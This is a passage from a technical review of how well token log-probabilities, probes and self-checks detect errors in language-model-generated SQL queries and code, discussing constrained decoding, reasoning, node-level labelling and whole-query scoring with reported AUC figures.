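A model may misread a question the same way every time. If it always wrongly maps "total sales" to the gross column, it might give that column a probability of 0.98, and no way of combining the token probabilities will expose the error. Drawing more samples won't help either, because they will contain the same error. Such errors limit the AUC that any score based on the model's own probabilities can reach.

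Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen answers per question and computed a score from how much the answers varied in meaning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports their main result: the score had an AUC of 0.46 for errors on which all fifteen answers agreed and 0.88 for other errors. The low figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose those errors for their agreement. The more informative finding is that these errors did not become rarer in larger models.

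Samples that all agree can still differ in their token log-probabilities. In early tests on single-table questions, Richardson found that log-probabilities helped identify wrong queries that all the samples shared. On the harder BIRD questions, log-probabilities predicted correctness no better than agreement among samples did.

A query can also be wrong because it omits something. *ErrorLLM* (2026), a system for repairing SQL, lists among its error types a missing column and a missing DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicate rows. A missing clause has no tokens and so no probability. For this reason, Hasson and Guo, who scored queries part by part, did not label omissions. If a query lacks a WHERE clause that the reference has, they do not count any of its parts as wrong because of that omission.

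Any score for a single part of a query should miss an omission, but a score for the whole query might catch it if the score includes the final token. Suppose the shop owner asks for this year's sales and the model stops after FROM orders. The token that ends the query competed with WHERE, so if the model gave WHERE a probability of 0.4, it gave the ending at most 0.6. This is an inference from how token probabilities work, and neither work measured it.

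### Constrained decoding

Software that enforces a grammar or schema changes the probabilities themselves. At each step it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the share of probability on permitted tokens the feasible mass, α. The probability of a valid string z under constrained decoding is then

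q(z | x) = Pr(z | x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

If the grammar allows only one token, that token gets a probability of exactly 1, however unlikely it was before. Suppose a schema requires a currency field to contain EUR or USD, and the document never states the currency. The model might give 0.90 to "unknown", 0.08 to EUR and 0.02 to USD. Masking removes the 0.90 on "unknown", which was strong evidence of a problem, and raises EUR to 0.80, which looks fairly confident. Masked probabilities should therefore miss errors when every permitted option is bad.

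Masking also distorts the relative probabilities of valid strings. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar requires exactly one 1. Without masking, the valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely. With masking, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the rest must be 00, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings get 1/4 each. Adding up masked probabilities over equivalent strings would therefore not recover the model's original probabilities.

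One remedy is to run the finished output through the model again without the mask. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system that does this for players' shirt numbers. The extra pass takes about 150 milliseconds, or 10% of the generation time, and yields a geometric mean for each field. A developer who relies on a provider's logprobs needs to know whether they are computed before or after masking.

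The distortion follows from arithmetic, and Reddy and colleagues show that it can reduce accuracy. On school maths problems with answers in JSON, a small model got 15.2% right under ordinary constrained decoding and 39.0% right when it first wrote an unconstrained draft. None of these three works tested whether masked or unmasked probabilities predict errors better, so the effect on AUC remains conjecture.

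### Post-training

After learning to predict text, most models are trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation, was much less well calibrated. This fits their theory, because only the first two kinds of training reward accurate probabilities.

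*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five providers on multiple-choice science and maths questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mistral's models were the main exception. The comparison is observational, since the researchers did not control how the models were trained.

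Both studies are about calibration, and overconfidence alone does not reduce AUC. AUC falls only if post-training shifts the scores of some queries more than others, or if it pushes so many scores close to 1 that they can't be told apart. The studies show that post-training can push probabilities towards 1, but whether this explains AUCs near 0.5 for SQL is an open question.

### Reasoning before the answer

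Many recent models write a passage of reasoning before they answer. The probability of a query then depends on every passage r that the model might have written:

Pr(query | x) = Σ Pr(r | x) × Pr(query | x, r), summed over all r.

When a model reasons before writing a query, the logprobs of the query's tokens measure only how likely the query is given the reasoning the model wrote. They don't measure how likely the model was to reason its way to a different query. Suppose the model's reasoning settles on the net column six times out of ten and on the gross column the other four, and the model then writes the chosen column with a probability of 0.99. The right and wrong queries get the same score, because nearly all the uncertainty was in the reasoning. Logprobs from the query alone should therefore be close to useless for detecting the error, though logprobs from the reasoning might still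 help.

There is good evidence from other tasks that models can settle on an answer early in their reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as several models reasoned. The probability was usually near 0 or near 1, and in most cases a single sentence moved it from one to the other. This shift often came within the first 13% to 23% of the reasoning for one Gemma model, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes the answer token as a readout of an earlier decision, but calls this an inference because the study observed only the high probabilities at the end.

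Ma and colleagues' results suggest that answer-token probabilities may vary little after a model has reasoned. On a hard set of maths problems, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking was right 81.0% of the time, and its answer-token scores had a calibration error of 0.190. This equals the model's error rate, as it would if every score were 1. A geometric mean over both the reasoning and answer tokens had a lower calibration error of 0.128. These results are evidence that the answer-token scores saturate, but they don't measure AUC, because tiny differences between scores near 1 could still rank answers.

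Althoubi comes closest to a controlled test, comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off while keeping the weights identical. The comparison covered two model sizes and five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions. In all ten combinations, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The two modes fail on different problems, which could explain the difference, but the result also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Reasoning thus seems to make errors more consistent, which makes disagreement between samples a less reliable warning sign.

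The same study reports that a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness in the 8B model with reasoning off, and error with reasoning on. This finding is based on the log-probability's weight in a formula that combined six signals, which was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. In the 32B model, both weights were negative, at −0.080 and −0.379. However, a signal can get a negative weight in such a formula because it overlaps with the others, even if higher values go with correct answers when it is used alone. The reversal in the 8B model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning generally reverses the relationship between log-probability and correctness, but it is a reason to check the direction of a score for each model.

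Müller and colleagues found that probabilities collapsed onto one answer in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. This seems to conflict with the saturated scores that Ma and colleagues got from a Qwen3 model, though one study used multiple-choice labels and the other used numbers. No experiment described here tested the same model on SQL with and without reasoning. Reasoning before answering may help explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC of 0.53, but Bouchard and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

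### The case for better aggregation

Token probabilities may indicate a possible error even when a score that combines them does not, although much of this argument assumes otherwise. In the shop example, the model gave 0.60 to gross and 0.35 to net, which shows clear uncertainty at the token that determined the column. If models usually split their probability this way when there is a real choice between columns, a score based on those tokens should detect many of the errors.

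Bouchard and colleagues' results support this view. They scored each output by its token entropy, using either the average over all tokens or the value at the least certain token. For Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average gave an AUC of 0.582 and the least certain token gave 0.770. For SQL by the same model, the AUCs were 0.528 and 0.623. A score based on the least certain token was the best of the token-probability scores in 12 of their 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Still, Richardson's AUC of 0.669 for the average logprob on BIRD shows that even a crude average can retain some signal.

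Hasson and Guo scored each column using only its own tokens, so brackets and keywords could not dilute the result. The AUC was 0.493, about chance, which counts against the idea that the model's doubt reliably appears at the wrong column. Inherited errors, consistent misreadings, and doubt about harmless differences, such as whether to write `net` or `o.net`, would each produce such a result. Better aggregation can correct for doubt about harmless differences, but it can't detect an error if the model gave every token a high probability.

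## Tests on single parts of a SQL query

Tests on single parts of a query check whether a model's token probabilities are low where the mistake occurs. They score each part using only its own tokens. Some repair tools already assume that low probabilities locate errors. *LecPrompt* (2024) describes one that computes the log-probability of every token in a program and treats tokens with unusually low values as likely logical errors.

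Hasson and Guo, of the software company Intuit, tested the assumption on SQL in November 2025. The log-probabilities of query parts had an AUC of 0.491, about chance, while a detector trained on labelled parts reached 0.765. The log-probability result holds up under closer checks, but much of the detector's advantage could come from the type of part alone.

### How each part gets a label

A parser turns a query into a syntax tree, whose nodes are elements such as clauses, functions, tables, columns and literal values. One name often produces two nodes. In `SELECT SUM(gross) FROM orders`, the column node contains a separate node for the identifier "gross".

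OmniSQL-7B, an open text-to-SQL model, generated queries for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. Execution correctness applies only to whole queries, so Hasson and Guo labeled each node with an algorithm that compares the generated query's tree with the reference query's tree in two passes.

The first pass starts at the top of the generated and reference trees. If two nodes and everything below them match, the algorithm labels that whole branch correct. Otherwise it labels the generated node wrong and compares each of its children with each child of the reference node. It then relabels containers such as SELECT, FROM, WHERE and = as correct if only their contents differ. The second pass searches the entire reference tree for a match to each node still labeled wrong, and relabels the node as correct if it finds one.

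The algorithm accepts `b = a` as a match for `a = b` and `b < a` as a match for `a > b`, and it ignores the choice of table alias. Names, numbers and functions have to be identical.

In the paper's worked example, the model writes `SELECT name FROM artists ORDER BY name` and the reference query is `SELECT name FROM artist WHERE name = 'A'`.

| Part of the generated query | After the first pass | After the second pass |
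|---|---|---|
| SELECT and FROM | Correct | Correct |
| name, after SELECT | Wrong | Correct |
| artists | Wrong | Wrong |
| ORDER BY | Wrong | Wrong |
| name, after ORDER BY | Wrong | Unclear |

The first pass marks the first "name" wrong only because the trees differ around it, and the second pass corrects this. The last row is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. According to its text, everything inside the extra ORDER BY clause stays marked wrong, but the second pass as printed would find "name" in the reference and mark it correct. The missing WHERE clause gets no label.

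These rules can label wrong nodes as correct and correct nodes as wrong. Suppose the shop owner wants the net price of orders with a gross price of 80, but the model swaps the columns and writes `SELECT gross FROM orders WHERE net = 80`. The second pass finds both columns in the reference, so every node of this wrong query counts as correct. Then suppose the owner asks for the largest payment. The reference is `SELECT MAX(net) FROM orders`, and the model writes `SELECT net FROM orders ORDER BY net DESC LIMIT 1`. Both queries return 90, but the nodes for sorting and limiting count as wrong. Label errors like these could explain part of the near-chance result.

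Hasson and Guo checked the algorithm on 13 pairs of short queries that they had also used while developing it. Five of the 13 fail without the second pass. They report no comparison with labels from independent annotators. *EXPO-SQL* (2026) instead locates errors by running a query one clause at a time and comparing the intermediate results. This should tolerate more differences in wording, but it identifies a faulty clause rather than a faulty column.

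### The detector's features

The detector is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. It has no access to the reference query. Its input for each node is a list of 72 features, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Structure | The node's type, its depth in the tree, the type of its parent |
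| Schema | Whether the table or column exists, whether an alias is valid at that point, whether a column name could belong to several tables |
| Names | Edit distance from an unknown name to the nearest valid one, use of digits, underscores or capitals |
| Context | An ungrouped column beside an aggregate such as SUM, mismatched data types in a comparison, the number of items in an IN list |

Features that don't apply to a node take a default value, so every node has a list of the same length.

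The column gross in the shop query passes all of these checks because it exists, has an unambiguous name and holds numbers that SUM can add. The column net also passes them. None of the features the paper describes compares the query with the question, so the detector has little evidence of an error when the model picks a valid but wrong column.

Several schema features detect errors that would make the database reject the query anyway, such as a reference to the table `artists` when only `artist` exists. Hasson and Guo do not report removing such queries, so these easily caught errors may have contributed to the AUC of 0.765.

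### Results by node type

For the first experiment, Hasson and Guo used 80% of the queries for each of BIRD's 11 development databases to train the detector and the other 20% to test it, so the training and test queries covered the same databases. The baseline was the mean log-probability of the tokens in each node.

| Node type | Share of nodes | Share wrong | AUC, detector | AUC, log-probability |
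|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 13.07% | 0.765 | 0.491 |
| Identifier | 40.06% | 9.74% | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| Column | 15.25% | 8.32% | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Literal | 5.99% | 10.35% | 0.696 | 0.424 |
| Table | 5.73% | 4.66% | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Table alias | 4.90% | 6.61% | 0.615 | 0.542 |

The paper reports an average AUC improvement of 27.44%. This is the percentage-point difference between the detector's AUC of 76.51 and the log-probabilities' AUC of 49.07, both calculated on all nodes pooled together. The relative increase is 56%. Averaging equally over the five listed node types instead gives an AUC of 60.0 for the detector and 49.4 for log-probabilities, a gain of 10.6 points.

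The detector did worst on tables and columns. For tables it was no better than chance, even on familiar databases. Choosing the wrong table or column is a central kind of semantic error, and a detector that isn't given the question has the least information about that choice.

Log-probabilities stayed close to chance in most of the listed types. For those types, at least, pooling did not hide a useful score.

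### How much node type explains on its own

The detector's pooled AUC of 0.765 is higher than its AUC for any listed type, which suggests that part of the pooled figure comes from comparing nodes of different types. The paper doesn't measure that part, but the proportions it reports are enough to estimate it roughly.

The five listed types make up 71.93% of all nodes. The remaining 28.07% include joins, functions, comparisons and sorting clauses. Out of 10,000 nodes, 1,307 are wrong, and 638 of those belong to the listed types. The other 669 errors fall among the 2,807 nodes of other types, an error rate of 23.8%.

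| Node type, riskiest first | Wrong nodes | Correct nodes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other types | 669 | 2,138 | 23.8% |
| Literal | 62 | 537 | 10.4% |
| Identifier | 390 | 3,616 | 9.7% |
| Column | 127 | 1,398 | 8.3% |
| Table alias | 32 | 458 | 6.6% |
| Table | 27 | 546 | 4.7% |

We can use only the error rate of each node's type as its risk score. Pairing each wrong node with each correct one gives about 11.4 million pairs. The wrong node has the riskier type in 51.4% of them, and both nodes have the same type in 27.1%. With half credit for ties, the AUC is 0.514 + 0.271 / 2 = 0.65.

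A list of six error rates scores 0.65, more than halfway from chance to the detector's 0.765. Giving each type within "all other types" its own error rate could raise the 0.65 but not lower it. The detector's features included the node's type, so it could learn the differences in error rate between types directly.

The published figures also limit how much the detector's performance within node types can contribute to its overall AUC of 0.765. Pairs of nodes from the same listed type make up only 14.5% of all pairs, and the detector's average AUC on them is 0.63. It must therefore average 0.79 on the remaining pairs, which either mix types or come from types that the paper doesn't list.

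The labelling rules may create some of the link between type and error. The algorithm clears SELECT and WHERE when only their contents are wrong, so these nodes rarely get an error label. The printed list of cleared containers doesn't include SUM or >. If the algorithm treats them as ordinary nodes, a wrong column inside SUM makes SUM wrong too, which would help explain the 23.8% error rate. Hasson and Guo criticise an earlier labelling method for this effect, so they may have handled it in a way the printed rules omit.

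Node type alone is no help to a reviewer who has to decide which of a query's four columns is wrong.

### Three unseen databases

Two further experiments tested the detector on three BIRD databases, on California schools, card games and toxicology, that were absent from its training data. One version of the detector was trained on queries to BIRD's other eight development databases, and the other on 67,901 queries to 453 databases from SynSQL-2.5M, a large synthetic collection. OmniSQL-7B wrote the queries in both cases.

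| Node type | AUC, trained on BIRD | AUC, trained on synthetic data | AUC, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.485 |
| Identifier | 0.504 | 0.561 | 0.486 |
| Column | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.468 |
| Literal | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Table | 0.526 | 0.528 | 0.469 |
| Table alias | 0.514 | 0.677 | 0.425 |

The version trained on BIRD was near chance for identifiers, tables and table aliases, and below chance for columns. It kept a modest AUC, 0.589, only for literals. Its pooled AUC was still 0.695, not far above the 0.65 that node type alone gives in the first experiment. The paper doesn't report the mix of node types for these three databases, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that this version's predictions on new databases relied mostly on which node types tend to be wrong.

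Hasson and Guo conclude that a detector performs better the closer its training data is to the test data. The pooled figures fit this conclusion, falling from 0.765 to 0.695 to 0.665 as the training data becomes less similar. But the detector trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on BIRD in four of the five listed types, and by a wide margin for table aliases. The BIRD detector's higher pooled figure must come from the unlisted types or from comparisons between types. The large synthetic collection looks like the better training set for checking a column or an alias in an unfamiliar database.

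### Limits of the test

These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model built specifically for SQL. A larger or more general model might distribute its probabilities differently.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, although some of its groups must be small. The first test set has about 307 queries. If we assume they average 20 nodes each, they contain about 370 literals, 38 of them wrong. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of 0.05 for the literals' log-probability AUC of 0.424, and a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.52. This interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, so there is no firm evidence that wrong literals get higher probabilities than correct ones. Errors cluster within queries, which makes the true interval wider.

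The abstract describes the detector's outputs as calibrated probabilities of error, but the paper reports only AUC, which doesn't measure calibration.

The comparison is also between a detector with 72 features and a single number, the log-probability. Hasson and Guo did not train a version that includes the log-probability as a 73rd feature. A score that ranks poorly by itself can still help when combined with other features, for instance if a low probability indicates an error in a literal but only a choice of name in an alias.

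The test scores only the nodes present in a query, so it can't detect missing clauses. Some systems avoid this gap by describing errors instead. *SQLens* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a query is correct and, if it isn't, listing its possible errors. *ErrorLLM* first detects which types of error are present, such as a missing column, and then uses a second model to analyse where and why each one occurs.

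### Errors in choosing tables and columns

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) describes a system in which one model lists the relevant tables and columns before another writes the query. The first model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fine-tuned for the task on BIRD's training questions. On the development questions, its token probabilities clustered around 1 for both correct and incorrect choices, which suggests one reason why log-probabilities may fail for a model trained on SQL tasks.

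The researchers conclude that methods based on these probabilities are useless here. They support this with a plot of the distribution but report no AUC, and small differences between probabilities near 1 could still separate some errors from correct outputs. But the plot is consistent with the near-chance results for OmniSQL-7B, another small model specialised for SQL.

They trained classifiers on the model's activations instead. To label the training data, they found the first token where the model's list differed from the correct one, replaced it with the right token and let the model continue, so that the mistake wouldn't affect later tokens. More than 90% of the wrong lists contained only one or two such errors. On BIRD, the classifiers detected these errors with an average AUC of 0.972 for tables and 0.967 for columns.

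These figures are far above the 0.483 and 0.569 for tables and columns in the first SQL experiment, but the tasks differ. The activations carry information about the question, which the 72 features apparently lack. The labels exclude inherited errors, and the test covers every token, including many that only complete a table name the model has already begun. Those tokens are easy to recognise as safe, so they raise the AUC without helping anyone choose between two tables.

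The practical benefit was still large. Without a detector, the model chose exactly the right set of tables for 79.7% of BIRD's questions. With several classifiers combined, the system declined to answer about 32% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of the rest. On about 13% of all questions, it declined even though the model would have been right.

### Token probabilities in lines of code

The most similar study outside SQL, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025), has better labels and tests log-probabilities somewhat more fairly. The researchers gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it, and the researchers kept the smallest change that made it pass. If neither model succeeded, they used a reference solution where one existed.

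A token counts as wrong if the repair changes it or inserts something directly before it, so missing code gets a label, unlike a missing clause in the SQL test. A program that passes its tests has no wrong tokens, however much it differs from the reference solution. Each line's score is its lowest token probability.

| Score | GPT-4o, lines | GPT-4o, tokens | Qwen, lines | Qwen, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
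| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with five other samples | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Probe on a 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Probe on a 7B model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Token probabilities were again close to chance for the small Qwen model, but weak but useful for GPT-4o. Two models are too few to show that size makes the difference, but the GPT-4o result shows that AUCs at this level of detail are not always near chance.

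The second row suggests that the models' uncertainty was detectable. To compute that row, Gros and Devanbu generated five more programs at a higher temperature and counted how many kept each token. An inherited error can have a high token probability and still be absent from programs that made a different choice earlier, so sampling can reveal uncertainty that the token's own probability does not reflect.

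After rescaling, the token probabilities predicted errors only slightly better than guessing the average error rate for every line. Platt scaling cut GPT-4o's calibration error for lines from 0.29 to 0.01, but mainly by moving nearly every score to that average. The Brier skill score measures improvement over the constant guess, with 0 for no improvement and 1 for perfect prediction. The rescaled token probabilities scored 0.03 and the larger probe scored 0.22.

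GPT-4o's activations are not available, so the probes used activations from Qwen models that processed the finished code. The probes' AUC for GPT-4o's lines was 0.76–0.78 when the training data included problems from the same collections as the test data, but it dropped to 0.55–0.67 when Gros and Devanbu held out a whole collection. On HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, both probes had an AUC of 0.55, while token probability had 0.70. On RepoCod, which takes its tasks from real GitHub projects, the probes had 0.66 and 0.63, and token probability had 0.63. Agreement between samples, which needs no training for ranking, reached 0.75 on RepoCod.

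Labelled data from the right kind of task thus matters about as much in code as in SQL. For an unfamiliar project, a few extra samples seem safer than a probe trained elsewhere.

### Finding the faulty line in a failed program

Once a test has failed, the remaining task is to find the fault by ranking the lines of the program. Differences in difficulty between programs can't inflate the result, because each line is ranked only against others in the same program.

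In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on the activations of two open models, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. On a mixture of correct and faulty programs, the probes ranked single lines with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.76. These rankings were hard to turn into warnings. Even in the data with the most errors, where 13.5% of Qwen3-Coder's lines were faulty, the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.32.

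The probe was more useful on programs already known to be wrong. For Qwen3-Coder, the three lines it ranked most likely to be faulty included a faulty line in 81% of these programs. Random guessing achieved 59%, because many of the programs had several faulty lines. For GPT-OSS-20B the figures were 71% and 38%, a larger gain over guessing. Klassert did not test log-probabilities on the same lines, so the thesis can't show whether activations were necessary.

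A detector can also take token probabilities as an input, a combination the SQL experiments did not test. In *FLARE*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on 10,504 faulty programs from 11 language models. For each name, keyword or operator, the detector receives the text, its syntactic type and the product of its token probabilities. A small neural network then scores each element in the context of the whole program, and each line gets the score of its most suspicious element.

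The detector ranked the faulty line first in 67 of 100 failed programs. The best competing method, which uses a model's activations, found the line in 63, and asking a language model found it in 51. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the detector's lead over the activation-based method could be chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the text and the syntactic types.

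Pointing out suspected lines made repairs more successful. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise its own failed programs in up to five rounds. With test results alone, it ended up solving 50.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. When each prompt also named the most suspicious line, it solved 54.9%.

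## Probability scores for whole SQL queries

Log-probabilities predict correctness much better for whole SQL queries than for single columns or tables. Hasson and Guo's near-chance result came from scoring each column or table using only its own tokens. In November 2024, Ramachandran and Sarawagi combined the probabilities of all the tokens in a query, and their best score reached an AUC of 0.797. This is the main evidence in favour of plain log-probabilities for SQL, but the result depends heavily on the formula used to combine them.

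### The product of token probabilities

An OpenAI model and CodeS wrote the queries. Four open models were then given the question and the schema and scored each query. The scoring models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which are general models, Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model for code, and CodeS itself, a 7-billion-parameter model for SQL.

| Benchmark and scoring model | Product | Minimum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
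|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, Llama 8B | 0.785 | 0.689 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Spider, Llama 70B | 0.797 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 0.580 |
| Spider, Codestral | 0.788 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.598 |
| Spider, CodeS | 0.746 | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| BIRD, Llama 8B | 0.746 | 0.667 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| BIRD, Llama 70B | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| BIRD, Codestral | 0.757 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| BIRD, CodeS | 0.730 | 0.651 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

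The product of the token probabilities had the highest AUC in all eight rows. On Spider, CodeS's token probabilities gave an AUC of 0.746 when multiplied and 0.539 when averaged geometrically, so the choice of formula alone can explain much of the disagreement between published results. The scoring model's size made little difference. Llama 70B's product had an AUC 0.012 higher than Llama 8B's on Spider and 0.001 higher on BIRD.

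Differences in difficulty between databases, which can inflate a pooled AUC, don't explain the results for Llama 70B's product. Its AUC within single databases averages 0.815 on Spider and 0.760 on BIRD, slightly above the pooled figures. The AUCs range from 0.555 on a Spider database about course teaching to 0.927 on one about poker players, but some of that spread is chance because Spider has only about 50 questions per database.

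The raw products of token probabilities were very poorly calibrated. Llama 8B's products had a calibration error of 0.682 on Spider, where the two models that wrote the queries were right 68.4% of the time on average. The error would be about this large if nearly all the scores were close to zero. Platt scaling cut it to 0.102.

Even after rescaling, few BIRD queries received a high score. With calibration data from other databases, a threshold of 0.9 on the product of Llama 70B's token probabilities accepted 41% of the correct queries on Spider, and 90% of the queries it accepted were correct. On BIRD, the same threshold accepted 2.8% of the correct queries, and 73% of the queries it accepted were correct. An AUC of 0.75 on BIRD was not enough to identify a useful number of queries that were safe to accept.

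### Length and difficulty

The product and the geometric mean rank queries of equal length in the same order. The product's lead of 0.165 to 0.217 on Spider therefore comes entirely from differences in query length.

The less favorable of two interpretations is that length is only a proxy for difficulty, the problem described earlier for any score that falls with length.

Alternatively, a long query may have a lower product because it involves more doubtful choices. Suppose one query has a single column at 0.7 and nine tokens at 1.0, and another has three columns at 0.7 and 27 tokens at 1.0. The geometric mean doesn't distinguish them, since it is 0.965 for both, but their products are 0.70 and 0.34. If the doubts are real and independent, these products are the chances that each query is right.

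Separating the two effects would require the AUC of the token count alone and the AUC of the product among queries of similar length. Ramachandran and Sarawagi report neither. They tried to correct for difficult questions by having a GPT model write ten structurally different queries for each question. They scored these with CodeS and subtracted the best score among the alternatives that returned a different result. The AUC barely changed on Spider (from 0.746 to 0.747) and fell on BIRD (from 0.730 to 0.701). The alternatives also differ in length, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

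Entezari Maleki and colleagues come closer to controlling for length by splitting queries into bands of up to 15 tokens, 16 to 25, and 26 or more. They found that scores generally worked less well on longer queries, and that the plain product's performance declined most. But the top band has no upper limit and holds 83% of the BIRD queries they counted, so length still varies a great deal within it. They also don't report the AUC of length alone, so it remains unknown how much of the product's success is due to length.

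### Asking a model to check the query

Ramachandran and Sarawagi also tested self-checking. They gave a model the question, the schema and the query, and asked it to answer A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. It is still based on token probabilities, but they are those of the model's verdict rather than of the query itself.

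| Scoring model | Self-check, Spider | Product, Spider | Self-check, BIRD | Product, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.489 | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.746 |
| Llama 70B | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.747 |

The paper's title phrase "No Need to Ask" fits the small model, whose self-check verdicts on Spider were no better than chance. For the large model, self-checking did about as well as the product of token probabilities on Spider and clearly better on BIRD. However, the BIRD comparison is uneven because the self-check prompt included BIRD's evidence and column descriptions, while the token-scoring prompt did not. Some of the 0.049 difference may come from that extra information.

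Two other models did worse at self-checking than Llama 70B. The model the paper calls GPT-4 reached an AUC of 0.701 on Spider and 0.707 on BIRD, and CodeLlama reached 0.600 and 0.621. When the GPT model had to state a probability as a number instead, its AUC fell to 0.598 and 0.584.

In Entezari Maleki and colleagues' study, self-checking was weak for all four models, with AUCs from 0.558 to 0.595. Those models judged their own queries, whereas the Llama models judged queries they had not written. A model that misreads a question when writing a query may misread it the same way when checking. None of the four is strong by current standards, and the improvement from Llama 8B to 70B suggests that a model's strength affects checking more than it affects the product of token probabilities.

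### The lowest token probability

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) introduced the minimum score for this task in *Calibrated Interpretation*, scoring a whole prediction by its least probable token. They reasoned that a prediction "is only as good as its weakest link", and argued that an average can hide one doubtful token among the many easy ones in a long program.

Their direct test of this idea measured calibration on SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a digital assistant that a model translates into small programs, rather than AUC on SQL. For two of the three models, the minimum had a much lower calibration error than the mean, at 0.062 against 0.169 for BART-large and 0.083 against 0.180 for T5-large. For the third, the two scores were about equally well calibrated.

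The researchers found that models that were well calibrated token by token on the assistant data were overconfident on Spider, the SQL dataset. As the questions became less like the training data, accuracy on Spider tended to fall while the models' confidence rose. Such a score will give some of its highest values to the riskiest queries. The researchers used small models they had fine-tuned for the task, so current models may behave differently.

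The minimum had the second-best AUC only on Spider, although Ramachandran and Sarawagi describe it as the second-best formula. On BIRD, the arithmetic mean beat it for three of the four scoring models. Their calibration figures suggest why the minimum did poorly. Llama 8B's raw minimum had a calibration error of 0.671 on Spider, again close to the share of correct queries, so nearly every query must have contained a token to which Llama gave a very low probability. When one model scores another's query, that low probability may reflect only a difference in style, such as lower-case keywords.

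Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, used a related score, the entropy at the least certain token, computed from the probabilities of the model that wrote the query. They fitted a filter that rejects doubtful queries and tested it on a cleaned version of Spider with unfamiliar databases. T5-large answered 63.4% of the questions correctly without the filter. The filter caught 79.5% of its errors but also rejected many correct queries, which lowered the share of questions answered correctly to 41.5%. For a GPT-4 system, which they had to score by average log-probability, the filter caught 98.2% of errors and lowered the share of correct answers from 76.5% to 18.8%. A more lenient threshold would have kept more of the correct queries but caught fewer errors.

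The weakest-token score worked better on EHRSQL, a set of hospital questions, some of which the database can't answer. The filter caught 91.9% of a larger T5 model's errors, while the model's correct answers fell only from 71.2% to 62.6%. Somov and Tutubalina conclude that their confidence scores detect unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries.

### A score that follows SQL syntax

Entezari Maleki and colleagues published their syntax-aware score at the AAAI conference in 2026. It changes the token probabilities before combining them:

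1. Drop tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces, redundant brackets, the optional AS, and INNER in INNER JOIN.
2. Add together the probabilities of upper-case and lower-case versions of a word.
3. Add together the probabilities of different orders where order doesn't matter, as in `SELECT a, b` and `SELECT b, a`.
4. Do the same for synonyms such as `!=` and `<>`, and for equivalent conditions such as `x=y` and `y=x`.
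5. Take the arithmetic mean or the product of the resulting probabilities.

Suppose the shop owner asks for all payments that were not zero, and the model writes `SELECT net FROM orders WHERE (net <> 0)`. With invented probabilities, the score works like this:

| Token | Probability | Change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | 0.55 | Add 0.44 for `select` | 0.99 |
| `net` | 0.90 | None | 0.90 |
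| `FROM` | 0.98 | None | 0.98 |
| `orders` | 0.97 | None | 0.97 |
| `WHERE` | 0.95 | None | 0.95 |
| `(` | 0.25 | Drop | – |
| `net` | 0.96 | None | 0.96 |
| `<>` | 0.30 | Add 0.65 for `!=` | 0.95 |
| `0` | 0.98 | None | 0.98 |
| `)` | 0.99 | Drop | – |

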